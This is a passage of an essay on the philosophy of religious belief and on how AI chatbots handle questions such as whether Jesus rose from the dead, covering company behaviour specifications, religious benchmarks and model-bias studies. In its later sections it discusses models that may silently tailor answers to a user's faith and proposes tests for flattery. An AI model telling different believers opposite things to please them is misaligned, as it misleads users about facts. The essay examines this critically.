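On this account, "God is love" is neither true nor false, though a speaker can say it sincerely or insincerely and can live up to it or fail to. The stories could be true, but that would make no difference to the speaker's religion. If Sam asked an AI whether he was right, it could at most tell him whether he was living as he said he would.

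Most believers would reject this description of themselves. The apostle Paul told the Christians of Corinth that if Christ had not been raised, their faith was in vain, which would be odd if the resurrection were only an encouraging story. Christians also give "God is love" as a reason to love other people, but if the sentence only declared an intention to love, it couldn't be a reason for that intention. Someone who asks, "If God is love, why do children get cancer?" uses the sentence without declaring any intention. Flew had already remarked in passing that treating religious utterances as disguised commands or wishes is unlikely to make them either orthodox or effective.

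Religious fictionalists make the stories central. Le Poidevin (2019), in *Religious Fictionalism*, asks whether religion can be viewed as a game of make-believe. *Metalinguistic Agnosticism, Religious Fictionalism and the Reasonable Believer*, a response to Le Poidevin, describes fictionalists as considering religious claims false at face value but true within a fiction. Similarly, it is false that a detective called Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but true in Conan Doyle's stories. Fictionalists live as if the religious story were true because they think doing so is good for them.

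A person can therefore be right about what happens in the Christian story or about whether the resurrection actually happened. An AI could agree with Sam that Jesus rises from the dead in the story, but so could any atheist who has read the Gospels. Sam would probably feel cheated if the AI agreed only in that sense.

How much this matters depends on the fictionalist's aim. Scott and Malcolm, in *Religious fictionalism*, distinguish a "hermeneutic" version, which describes how people already use religious language, from a "revolutionary" one, which proposes that they change it. The hermeneutic fictionalist holds that someone can sincerely affirm that God created the universe without believing it. Creationists who reject geology because of Genesis show that this does not describe all believers. The revolutionary fictionalist can admit that believers mean what they say, because he is recommending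 that they stop meaning it literally. But the benefits of religion might not last if they did. A mother who prays for her sick child may get little comfort from it if she is sure that nobody is listening.

Leng makes the line between the two harder to draw. She thinks that if a professed fictionalist behaves exactly like believers whose grief looks like make-believe, it may be better to say that he is making believe too than that he has slipped into believing in God. Van Leeuwen's theory resembles hermeneutic fictionalism about some believers, but he doesn't assume that their doctrines are false.

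### Accepting without believing

We can also treat a religious sentence as an ordinary claim and ask whether the speaker has to believe it. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston distinguishes belief from acceptance, an idea he took mainly from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. We don't choose our beliefs, and when we consider whether something we believe is so, we feel that it is. To accept a claim is to decide to use it as a premise when we think and act. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build her whole case on it, whether or not she believes it.

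A person can also believe something without accepting it. A judge may believe that a defendant is guilty because of a confession she has had to exclude, but refuse to accept that guilt when she gives her verdict. *Belief, faith, and acceptance* argues along these lines that neither belief nor acceptance entails the other.

Alston thought that faith needs acceptance but not necessarily belief. On his view, a Christian could still have faith if she no longer felt that God exists but had decided to go on praying, confessing and bringing up her children on the assumption that he does. The claim she accepts is still true or false, so an AI could agree or disagree with it even though she doesn't believe it.

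*Alston on belief and acceptance in religious faith* (2009) objects that degrees of confidence describe Alston's cases equally well. The Christian may be 0.6 confident that God exists and think the stakes are high enough to act on that. This seems right for many doubters, but not for the lawyer, who would build the same case at 0.1 confidence. We could find out which of them the Christian resembles by asking whether she would keep praying if she became nearly certain that God didn't exist.

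### Committing without checking first

Faith seems to involve more than belief or acceptance. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, points out that she can't have faith that the Nile is the longest river in Egypt, because she doesn't care whether it is. You also can't have faith that a friend passed an exam once she has shown you her grade. You can have faith in a claim only if it matters to you and could still be false given your evidence.

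Buchak rejects the idea that faith means being more confident than the evidence allows, since people who think their confidence is too high normally lower it. She also denies that faith means acting as if you were certain. Someone who acted as if certain that God exists would bet a million dollars on it to win a penny, and no religion asks for that.

On her own account, a person acts on faith in a claim if two things are true:

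- The act is a risk. It is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if the claim is false.
- The person prefers to commit to the act before looking at any more evidence, rather than look first and then decide.

Ann and Erin are both 0.9 confident that Dan can keep a secret, and they have the same evidence and the same amount to lose. Ann tells him her secret. Erin first asks a third person about him, hears that he is trustworthy, and then tells him hers. Both confide in Dan, but only Ann shows faith in him.

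Faith in this sense doesn't require avoiding evidence. In Buchak's *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, a theologian with faith keeps studying arguments about God, but her commitment to the Christian life doesn't depend on how they turn out.

Refusing to check looks irrational, because better-informed people usually make better decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers your expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Checking can still be a mistake if it takes time or other resources. A man who spends ten years investigating whether God exists before becoming a monk loses ten years of monastic life. But many people would say that faith means not checking even when checking is free.

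Buchak argues that this can be rational for people who give bad outcomes more weight than they would get in an average. Her example in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (Buchak, 2017) is Mary, who wants to go into business with her colleague Andy while investigators are looking into whether he committed fraud. Suppose, with slightly simpler numbers than Buchak's, that Mary is 0.9 confident that Andy is innocent. The partnership is worth 10 to her if he is and 0 if he isn't. A partnership with Bob would be worth 7 either way. Mary loses nothing by waiting for the investigators' report. There is a one in three chance that it will go against Andy and lower her confidence to 0.8. Otherwise, it will raise her confidence to 0.95.

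Buchak's method starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If Mary is cautious, the weight might be the square of the probability. Choosing Andy now guarantees her at least 0 and gives her a 0.9 chance of gaining 10. The weight is 0.9 squared, or 0.81, so the choice is worth 8.1, which is more than choosing Bob is worth.

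If the report goes against Andy, choosing him will be worth only 0.8 squared times 10, or 6.4, and Mary will switch to Bob. Waiting for the report therefore leads to one of these outcomes:

| What happens if Mary waits | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The report clears Andy, and he is guilty | 0.033 | 0 |
| The report goes against Andy, so she chooses Bob | 0.333 | 7 |
| The report clears Andy, and he is innocent | 0.633 | 10 |

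Mary has a 0.967 chance of getting at least 7 and a 0.633 chance of getting 3 more, so waiting is worth 0.967² × 7 + 0.633² × 3, or about 7.74. This is less than 8.1, so she should choose Andy without reading the report, even though it is free.

The report hurts her because it isn't conclusive enough. Even when it goes against Andy, he is innocent four times out of five, so a bad report would usually scare her away from the better partner. Someone who simply maximised expected utility would lose nothing by reading it. To that person, choosing Andy is worth 9 now and would be worth 8 after a bad report, so she would choose him anyway, and her expected utility is 9 whether or not she waits for the report.

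The result changes if the check is reliable. A report certain to reveal the truth would guarantee Mary at least 7, with a 0.9 chance of 10, and would be worth 9.43, so she should wait for it. The same would apply to a believer deciding whether to consult an AI, since that is also a way of seeking evidence.

Blind faith isn't rational on this theory either. With these payoffs, Mary needs to be about 0.84 confident in Andy before she should choose him over Bob, compared with 0.7 for someone who maximises expected utility. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), published on Why Evolution Is True, Buchak tells her critics that she never meant to say faith is rational without enough confidence.

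Many decision theorists reject Buchak's way of weighting risks, and Mary's case shows one reason. If Mary could read the report and be sure of choosing Andy anyway, reading it would do her no harm. She avoids it because she knows it would change her mind, and that changing it would then be rational. Buchak answers that people need commitments that outlast their bad moments, because otherwise they could never finish a long and risky project such as a marriage. But such commitments can also make people easier to defraud, as when a man has promised never to check on his business partner.

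Buchak's account suggests another reason why Sam might seem unmoved by evidence. Van Leeuwen tests whether a conviction disappears when a person *notices* contrary evidence, while Buchak describes someone who doesn't look for it. Sam could have an ordinary factual belief that Jesus is alive, one that evidence like an obituary would destroy, and still see no reason to read books that might contain such evidence.

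### Convictions that inquiry depends on

Mary could check on Andy but decides not to, whereas for some claims it is hard to see what a check would be. In *On Certainty*, notes from the end of his life, Wittgenstein asked what it would be like to doubt that he had two hands. If he were wrong about that, he could hardly trust his eyes to correct him. Philosophers call such commitments "hinges" because inquiry depends on them as a door depends on its hinges.

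In *Religious credences as hinges* (2025), Alberto Cavallarin and Hans Van Eyghen propose that what Van Leeuwen calls religious credences are hinges of this kind. They argue that a belief, religious or not, stops responding to evidence when it becomes central to someone's identity and worldview. "God does not exist" could be a hinge for an atheist. Conversely, Christians would readily revise their opinions about the life of a minor apostle, because little else depends on those opinions.

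The proposal differs from Van Leeuwen's theory on both settings and inference. Someone who has "God exists" as a hinge would rely on it in every setting and fit his other beliefs around it, so it would belong on the first of Van Leeuwen's maps. The proposal also makes religious conviction look more reasonable. Nobody can reason without taking something for granted, and some philosophers hold that we are entitled to trust our hinges as long as we have no reason to think them false.

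Van Leeuwen (2025), in *Capturing Cognitive Flexibility*, replies with the System for Doubt Test. A claim is a hinge for someone only if that person has no plausible way of looking at things from which to doubt it. He is sure that his front door is locked, but he can easily make sense of the idea that it is open, so his belief isn't a hinge. He grants that God's existence may be a hinge for some people. But Luhrmann and others have found that many believers doubt it and struggle to stop doubting. Hardly anyone would find it senseless to ask whether demons exist, or whether Jonah spent three days inside a whale.

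Van Leeuwen seems right about Jonah. His test also suggests that hinges will be more common in some places than in others. Christians in an American city know plenty of people who live without God, so they have another view from which to doubt their own. In a village where everybody takes the ancestors into account, a person may have no such view, and the ancestors' existence could be as basic to her as the existence of the ground.

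A hinge can still be true. The world either existed before you were born or it didn't, even if you can't investigate anything without assuming it did. But someone who holds a claim as a hinge takes a contrary answer as a sign that its source is faulty. If a thermometer shows your bath at 300 degrees, you conclude the thermometer is broken. A person for whom "God exists" is a hinge would treat an argument for atheism in much the same way.

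### Signals of loyalty

A conviction can also be useful as a signal to other people. The philosophers Eric Funkhouser and Daniel Williams have argued that some beliefs serve partly this purpose. Williams is particularly interested in beliefs that outsiders find absurd. A member who looks foolish to everyone outside the group for holding such a belief has fewer places to go if he leaves, so the other members have more reason to trust him.

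Such a signal could be an ordinary belief. People are fairly good at spotting insincerity, so the safest way to signal a belief may be to hold it. Van Leeuwen thinks identity markers partly explain why disputes about climate change become polarised.

Van Leeuwen argues that a doctrine can't mark a group if everybody accepts it, which suggests a test. In a town where everyone says that Jesus is alive, we would expect the churches to put more weight on doctrines that divide them. People shouldn't shift their emphasis in this way when a factual belief doesn't mark a group. For example, they wouldn't stop insisting that a bridge is closed because the next village had found out too.

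Unlike Braithwaite's declaration, a signal can have content that is true or false. A football scarf shows loyalty without making a claim, but when Sam tells his congregation that Jesus is alive, he may be both showing that he is one of them and making a claim about a man who died in Jerusalem. He could be entirely loyal and still be wrong about the man. If he dropped the claim as soon as an AI gave him good evidence against it, the congregation would learn something about his loyalty even if the AI was right.

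## What AI developers promise and what their models say about religion

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Both companies commit their models to honesty, which is the nearest thing Sam has to a promise that an AI will agree with him if he's right. How much this helps him depends on whether the companies treat "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" as a question of fact, a matter of opinion, or a question to answer from inside a religion.

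### OpenAI's defaults

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec into two groups. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever a user asks for. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else, though a model can adjust its tone to suit a user without being asked. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults too, but only an explicit instruction can override them, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

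Suppose Sam mentions his church while asking for help with a letter, and later asks about the resurrection. His remark is a clue about the tone he would like, not an instruction to treat Christianity as true. If he writes "Answer as a Christian would", he is asking for an answer from a Christian perspective and will know that he is getting one.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also explicitly set a model's point of view, so a diocese could presumably offer a chatbot that always answers as a Catholic. OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never deliberately compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

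It is less clear what objectivity requires here. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the rules of an earlier version of the Spec. The first seems meant for questions like the boiling point of water, and the second for questions like the right level of tax. The resurrection is an alleged event, which suggests the first rule applies, but people disagree about it as persistently as they do about tax.

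OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

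Newsroom America reports that under the new Spec, models should use past conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. After a year of chats, ChatGPT's memory may include a good deal about Sam's faith. When he asks what Jesus wants him to do about his job, that information is a reason to answer in Christian terms. But Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Spec that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model could make that mistake by silently assuming that Sam wanted a devotional answer, or that he wanted an argument about whether Jesus is alive.

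### Anthropic's exception for frameworks

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as praising a gift it dislikes. It should sincerely assert only what it believes, with the confidence it actually has, and should not mislead people through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

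Anthropic also allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself. Otherwise, Claude would have to tell Sam how likely it thinks the resurrection is. On contested political topics such as abortion, Anthropic wants Claude to discuss the arguments while maintaining a "professional reticence" about its own view.

An exception also applies to questions asked within a framework. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes clear that Claude is describing a practice, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks of tarot. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain what Easter means to Christians, or what karma means to Hindus, without endorsing either religion.

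This covers many religious questions, but probably not "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", which is more like "Does tarot work?" than "What does the Hanged Man mean?" For a question like that, Claude has to follow the ordinary rules, which let it give a calibrated answer or openly decline to give one, but not answer vaguely.

Whether Claude should decline to say if the resurrection happened depends on how much the question resembles the one about abortion. Both are controversial, and Anthropic has a general reason for caution, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make everyone's opinions more alike. However, the dispute over abortion is largely about values, so a model can stay out of it and still give the user every relevant fact. If it stays out of the dispute over the resurrection, it withholds its estimate of whether an event took place.

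Anthropic adds that Claude should be careful with frameworks that could hurt someone, and mentions alternative medicine. So a Christian Scientist who asks how to pray about a lump in her breast should presumably get more than an explanation of her church's doctrine.

Elon Musk has said that xAI, the company that makes Grok, aims to build an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. This aim appears to treat religion as a matter of fact like any other. It doesn't specify what Grok should do when it can't find the truth, or when people disagree about what would count as evidence.

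These are all statements of intent. OpenAI writes the Spec to be up to about three months ahead of its models' behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Grading models against a creed

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, tested the free versions of seven AI systems that were current in 2025 for its *AI Christian Benchmark*. Its researchers asked each system seven religious questions that people often type into Google, including "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Is the Bible reliable?", and gave no further context. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the coalition's own Protestant emphasis.

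A DeepSeek model scored highest, closely followed by the search engine Perplexity. The graders thought that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave roughly equal space to all sides, and that Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Llama model broadly led readers away from Christianity. "What is the gospel?" was the only question on which the seven systems averaged above 57. Although its maker talks about truth, Grok usually hedged by saying that most of the questions had no satisfactory or scientific answer. In one answer about suffering, it cited a post by an X user called "PooopPeee2".

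Of the answers about the resurrection, DeepSeek's and Llama's differed the most. DeepSeek's answer was yes, "according to the teachings of Christianity", with the added claim that many scholars consider the event highly probable. Llama's answer was that there was "limited empirical evidence to support or refute the resurrection" and that belief in it depends largely on faith.

Neither model's response included a position on whether Jesus rose. DeepSeek's "yes" reports Christian teaching and would be accurate even if his body had stayed in the tomb. Its remark about scholars suggests that the resurrection is likely, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many of the scholars who write about the resurrection are Christians. Llama's response described the resurrection as a matter of private interpretation, but it also included the factual claim that there isn't much evidence either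 way. Sceptics would object that everything we know about dead bodies is evidence against the resurrection, and many Christians would object that the early testimony is good evidence for it.

The DeepSeek model was "R1 0528 Qwen3 8B", which combines DeepSeek's R1 with a model from Alibaba and is far smaller than R1. The coalition calls the Llama model "Llama 3.7", but Meta's numbered releases went from 3.3 to 4, so it is unclear which model this was. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and the coalition reported much better early results for Llama 4.

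A high score also doesn't show that a model tracks the truth about Christianity. An AI that only recited a catechism would score very well. The coalition says that every system it tested can already get full marks if the user asks for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed. So the benchmark measures which point of view a model adopts when the user doesn't specify one. This is useful to know because most people who type "Who is Jesus?" don't add a creed.

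The Gospel Coalition thinks the scores differ because of "alignment", the stage at which developers train a model to behave as they want. It points out that some models began most of their answers to a question with the same sentence, and considers this too unlikely to happen without human interference. But a chatbot tends to choose likely words, so it will often begin its answers to the same question in the same way. One could test the idea by asking the models about a topic no developer worries about, such as suspension bridges, and checking whether the openings repeat there too.

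The coalition also suggests that DeepSeek did well because humans had interfered less with its religious answers. Where DeepSeek did badly, the coalition wonders whether the Chinese government had asked for censorship. If the coalition explains both high and low scores by the level of interference, no score could count against its theory.

The coalition has interests of its own. It asks readers for donations to the project and plans to reorganise its website of more than 99,000 pages so that AI models can use it better. It acknowledges the test's weaknesses, including the small number of questions and the limits of grading by hand.

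### When nobody asked about religion

People also ask AI about grief, marriage and guilt without mentioning God. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports on three May 2026 studies of such questions by the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI. The consortium's researchers come from Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) universities.

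Researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to personal and ethical questions, and collected 11,250 ratings. They also tested 27 models on 150 questions. The results on how often religion came up cover 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that were new at the time.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
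|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The two columns measure different things, so we can't use the gap between them to work out how often a model *should* mention religion. If 59% of people expected religion in the answer to every question about grief, a model that followed the majority would mention it every time. People may also expect religion in an answer without wanting it there. But the models mention religion so rarely that they probably leave it out of many answers where most Americans would expect it.

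David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, said that the models tell people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. This omission has little to do with whether a model tracks the truth about religion. A model can suggest that a widow speak to her rabbi without making any claim about God, and the rabbi may help her whether or not Judaism is true. The researchers want models to recognise when religion is relevant, without bringing it up everywhere or assuming that the user wants it.

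They also found that when users asked about converting, every model showed a repeatable bias towards some beliefs and away from others, which bears more directly on truth. The models favoured Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

This only superficially resembles the agreement about religion that Shulman predicted. Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism contradict each other on who Jesus was and what happens after death, so a model that favours all three can't be doing so because it has found them all to be true. The models also learned from much the same text, whereas Shulman imagined groups that had each built their own system. Their preferences may simply reflect the warmth or hostility with which people write about each religion.

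The bias also partly conflicts with the Gospel Coalition's picture of AI leading people away from Christianity, because a model could hedge about whether Jesus rose from the dead and still encourage someone who says she is thinking of becoming a Catholic.

### Giving a verdict

The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion* also proposes what models should do instead. It compares three policies, using the question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" as its example. Under the first, the model weighs the evidence and answers.

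The manifesto's author thinks this would bring accusations of bias and perhaps lawsuits. He also warns Christians who might like the verdict on Jesus that the same technology might rate Joseph Smith and Muhammad as probably true prophets. That is a good point about consistency but a weak objection to verdicts, because anyone who wants an honest verdict on their own religion has to accept that other religions may also receive favourable ones.

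The Gospel Coalition makes a stronger religious objection in the benchmark report, arguing that AI models mistake common claims for true ones. It says that models trained on the writings of the early 1600s would all have concluded that Galileo was wrong. If so, a model's answer about the resurrection would be only an average of what people have written about it. However, the Galileo claim is a guess about what a model would do, and the objection would be much weaker if a model passed Shulman's proposed test with data from 1900.

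A secular critic might be happy with a verdict of "almost certainly not" and still dislike the policy. Companies want believers as customers, so they would be under pressure to soften any verdict that upset believers. The critic might also share Anthropic's worry about one model influencing millions of people's opinions at once. Still, this is the only one of the policies under which Sam would find out whether the AI agrees with him.

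### Listing the views

Under the second policy, the model reports what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each say and leaves the user to decide. The manifesto's author grants that this keeps companies out of disputes they are badly placed to judge. But he complains that it squeezes each religion into about 150 words and makes every view look about equally good.

Secular critics can make the second complaint too, because a list can present historical findings as one more perspective. For example, GPT-4o's answer to "Who is Jesus?", reproduced in the benchmark report, says under "Islamic Perspective" that most Muslims believe Jesus was not crucified. A few lines later, under "Historical Perspective", it says that historians generally agree he was. It doesn't point out the conflict. A careful reader could work out what the evidence suggests, but someone skimming the headings might conclude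 that whether Jesus was crucified is a matter of perspective.

Models that treat religion as a matter of opinion can also treat questions that aren't religious this way. When the testers asked whether Jesus was a real person, Llama usually began by calling this "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians". Atheists and Christians have equal reason to object to that answer, because very few historians doubt that he existed. GPT-4o correctly reported that historians agree.

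### Answering from inside a religion

The manifesto's author prefers a third policy. The model first states that the question is about Christianity and that it will answer from the perspective of "the historic Christian faith". It then gives several hundred words on Christian arguments for the resurrection and Christian replies to sceptics, and ends by offering to discuss another perspective. The policy would apply only to basic doctrines on which a religion's followers strongly agree. Where they disagree, the model would summarise their various views.

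He argues that every religion would get a full and accurate hearing and nobody could accuse the company of taking sides. These are advantages, particularly for small religions that little has been written about. But he judges the policies mainly by whom they would upset, and gives little weight to whether the user learns what is true.

A secular critic would probably call the answer Christian apologetics, even with its label, because it includes replies to the sceptics but not the sceptics' own case. The label does make the answer more honest. Under Anthropic's rule for frameworks, the opening paragraph might make it clear enough that the answer is given within a Christian framework, as context does for questions about tarot. But the user asked whether something happened, and the model told her why Christians think it did. If she reads quickly, she may mistake that explanation for an answer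 to her question.

The policy also requires someone to decide what counts as a religion and who speaks for it. Dorothy Martin's followers agreed strongly that extraterrestrials had warned her of a flood. A model following this policy, if asked about the flood in early December 1954, might have had to make their case for several hundred words. Some people who call themselves Christians think the resurrection was spiritual rather than bodily, so describing the "universally held" view requires deciding whether to count them.

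A company could also apply the policy in two ways. The model could answer from the religion the question is about, as in the manifesto, or from the religion of the person asking, as Sam might expect from a chatbot that remembers his church. The table below shows the answers Sam and his Muslim neighbour would get under each approach if they both asked whether Jesus rose from the dead.

| Policy | Sam gets | His neighbour gets |
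|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict | The model's estimate | The same estimate |
| List the views | The list | The same list |
| Answer from the question's religion | The Christian answer | The Christian answer |
| Answer from the asker's religion | The Christian answer | The Muslim answer |

Only the answer in the last row depends on who is asking, as a sycophantic AI's would. It can still be honest if the model makes clear whose belief it is describing, because "Muslims believe that he was never crucified" is true no matter who is asking. If the model leaves out "Muslims believe that", it is telling two people opposite things about whether Jesus was crucified.

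It isn't always obvious which religion a question is about, either. Christians and Muslims both have teachings about the crucifixion, so "Did Jesus die on the cross?" concerns both religions. The manifesto's policy gives no clear reason to answer it from only one religion's perspective.

Which version suits Sam depends partly on his state of mind, which is in dispute. If his conviction is a religious credence in Van Leeuwen's sense, an answer from inside Christianity may be exactly what he wanted. If he believes in the resurrection as a plain fact, he already knows what Christians say about it, and the answer gives him no evidence about whether they are right.

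Models may already adjust their answers to the user's faith without notifying the user. The Gospel Coalition quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his own ChatGPT has learned his culture and values, and that a free account without his history is "really really different". The coalition's testers found that even a new account with a new email address could pass on enough information to skew the results.

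The coalition plans to add a "flattery index" to the next version of its benchmark. Testers would ask a model what the Bible says about an issue, ask again after telling it about their background or tradition, and measure how much the answer changed. Some change would be reasonable, because Catholic Bibles contain books that Protestant ones leave out. A good answer about prayers for the dead should therefore cite different passages for a Catholic than for a Baptist.

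A follow-up question would show whether a model is flattering users or being tactful. The testers could ask whether Jesus died on the cross, once as a Christian, once as a Muslim and once with no stated faith. After each answer, they would add, "I'm not asking what my religion teaches. Did it happen?" The first answers could reasonably differ in emphasis, but if the model then told the Christian that it happened and the Muslim that it didn't, it would be flattering at least one of them.

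## Can the promise be made to every believer at once?

An AI that tells everyone the same thing about the crucifixion is bound to disappoint somebody. A company could still promise a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist that its AI will agree with them if they're right, without deceiving any of them. For a claim *p*, the promise has the form "if *p*, the AI asserts *p*", so the company is making three promises:

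- If Christianity is true, the AI asserts Christianity.
- If Islam is true, the AI asserts Islam.
- If atheism is true, the AI asserts atheism.

At most one of these views can be true as a whole, but a conditional promise binds the company only if its condition is met. If Islam is true, the company's AI has to assert Islam, and the company owes the Christian and the atheist nothing. The same reasoning applies if either of the other views is true. If all three are false, perhaps because Hindus are right, the company owes nothing to anyone in the group. The company can therefore keep all three promises whatever the truth is, so the promises are consistent even though the views contradict each other. Similarly, a bookmaker can promise every customer to pay out if their horse wins.

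The promises stay consistent if the company adds "and only if you're right". The AI then has to assert the true view and none of the false ones.

### Agreeing about what, and with how many

The company does have to specify which claim *p* is. Sam says that Jesus is alive, and so would most Muslims, who believe that Jesus did not die and that God took him up to heaven. If the AI said "Jesus is alive", Sam and his Muslim neighbour could both think they had won. The Gospel Coalition gives another example, the word "atonement", which religions define differently.

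Whole creeds are also a crude unit. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Reason and Belief in God*, points out that belief in God is as central to Judaism and Islam as it is to Christianity. Taking claims one at a time, we get a more mixed picture, assuming the atheist accepts what historians generally say about the crucifixion:

| Claim | Christian | Muslim | Atheist |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a God | Yes | Yes | No |
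| Jesus died on the cross | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jesus rose from the dead | Yes | No | No |

If there is a God, and Jesus died on the cross and stayed dead, a truth-tracking AI would agree with each of the three people on exactly two of the three claims.

Suppose Christians, Muslims and atheists are each 95% confident in their whole view and trust the AI to find the truth. Together they expect 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, agreements, but the AI can agree with at most one group because their views conflict. At least two groups will therefore be disappointed, though each thinks the chance of that is one in 20. Their average confidence would have to be a third or less for their expectations to be consistent.

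Someone who is 95% confident should think that a ticket paying £1 if the AI endorses her view is worth 95p. The bookmaker could sell one ticket to each of the three groups, collect £2.85 and never pay out more than £1, all without telling them anything false. The same overconfidence makes the company's promise attractive to all three groups, though the company isn't charging for it.

### What an AI can find out

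The company has also promised more than it can deliver, because an AI can only judge a doctrine by evidence, and evidence can be misleading. Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, imagines that he is a suspect in a crime. He had the means, a motive, the opportunity and a record of such crimes, and a credible witness claims to have seen him at the scene. But he clearly remembers spending that afternoon on a solitary hike miles away, so he knows he is innocent. An AI that investigated the case should conclude from the evidence available to everyone that he probably did it. It would then disagree with someone who was right, even though it had made no mistake in its reasoning.

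The same problem can arise with religious doctrines. Suppose an AI finds evidence that is three times as likely to exist if a doctrine is true as if it is false. If the AI's confidence in the doctrine started at 0.01, the odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, and its confidence rises to about 0.03. If it started at 0.9, the odds go from 9:1 to 27:1, and its confidence rises to about 0.96. Both changes are correct. But if the AI asserts only what it takes to be at least 0.95 probable, it will call the doctrine very unlikely in the first case and endorse it in the second.

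More evidence would reduce the difference. Seven independent pieces of that strength would raise the AI's probability from 0.01 to about 0.96. But for events in the first century, it may never get them. Documents also count for less if they aren't independent, and most scholars think that Matthew and Luke copy a good deal from Mark. If God once healed a shepherd and nobody wrote about it, the AI couldn't find out, however intelligent it was. The AI may therefore not endorse a true doctrine that has little evidence. In Nozick's terms, it would fail the adherence condition, which is the one the promise is about.

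It also isn't clear how confident the AI must be to count as agreeing. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9, Plantinga thinks you should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. By that standard, an AI that gave the resurrection a probability of 0.9 wouldn't agree with Sam, who says it happened.

### Where to start

If the starting point matters so much, the company will want a neutral one. A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions one that gives Christianity a probability of 31.1%, Islam 24.9% and Hinduism 15.2%, roughly their shares of the world's population. The commenter offers these figures as an example of taking modesty too far, which seems right. In the year 100, the same method would have given Christianity almost no chance, although some people who had known the apostles may still have been alive.

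Dividing the probability equally doesn't work either, because the result depends on how one lists the options. An AI that divides it between "there is a God" and "there is no God" gives God's existence a probability of 0.5. Dividing it among Christianity, Islam and atheism gives about 0.67. A sceptic might start instead from how often dead people come back to life, which makes the resurrection extremely improbable. But the philosopher Richard Swinburne (2001), in *Plantinga on warrant*, replies in effect that the resurrection's probability depends on whether there is a God who might raise someone. He thinks the historical evidence for the resurrection is too weak on its own, but strong enough if we already have reason to believe in God.

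Existing models have starting points too, whether or not anyone chose them. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six language models a story about an invented village where two men forecast the level of the river. One was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various explanations of village events were to be true, such as that a summer fever came from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. When nobody endorsed the spiritual explanations, the models gave them average ratings between 0 and 7.

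The models also treated the forecasters' records differently for natural and spiritual explanations. In five of the six models, a natural explanation scored 18 to 30 points higher if the better forecaster endorsed it than if the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points. The ratings for spiritual explanations were so close to zero that they might have had little room to change, so Guan also had the models answer as lifelong villagers in a world where people take spirits to exist. This raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The difference in treatment remained in four of those five models and disappeared in the fifth, a Qwen model.

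This isn't necessarily a bias, since a man can know a lot about rivers and nothing about ghosts. But Guan also tested what happened when the better forecaster said that a river spirit told him the levels. The chance of guessing at least 18 weeks right was about 1 in 5,000, so he must have been getting information from somewhere. An AI that takes spirits seriously should count his record as some evidence for one, while an AI that starts out thinking spirits almost certainly don't exist should suspect that he secretly looks at the river. The models behaved like the second AI. When he credited a spirit, they gave his endorsement less weight on natural explanations and hardly any more on spiritual ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, when answering as a villager, gave it noticeably more weight on spiritual ones.

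DeepSeek's model seems to have made the opposite mistake. It was about 31 points more confident in claims about God and the afterlife when the better river forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did. Guan used only eight pairs of explanations. All six models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

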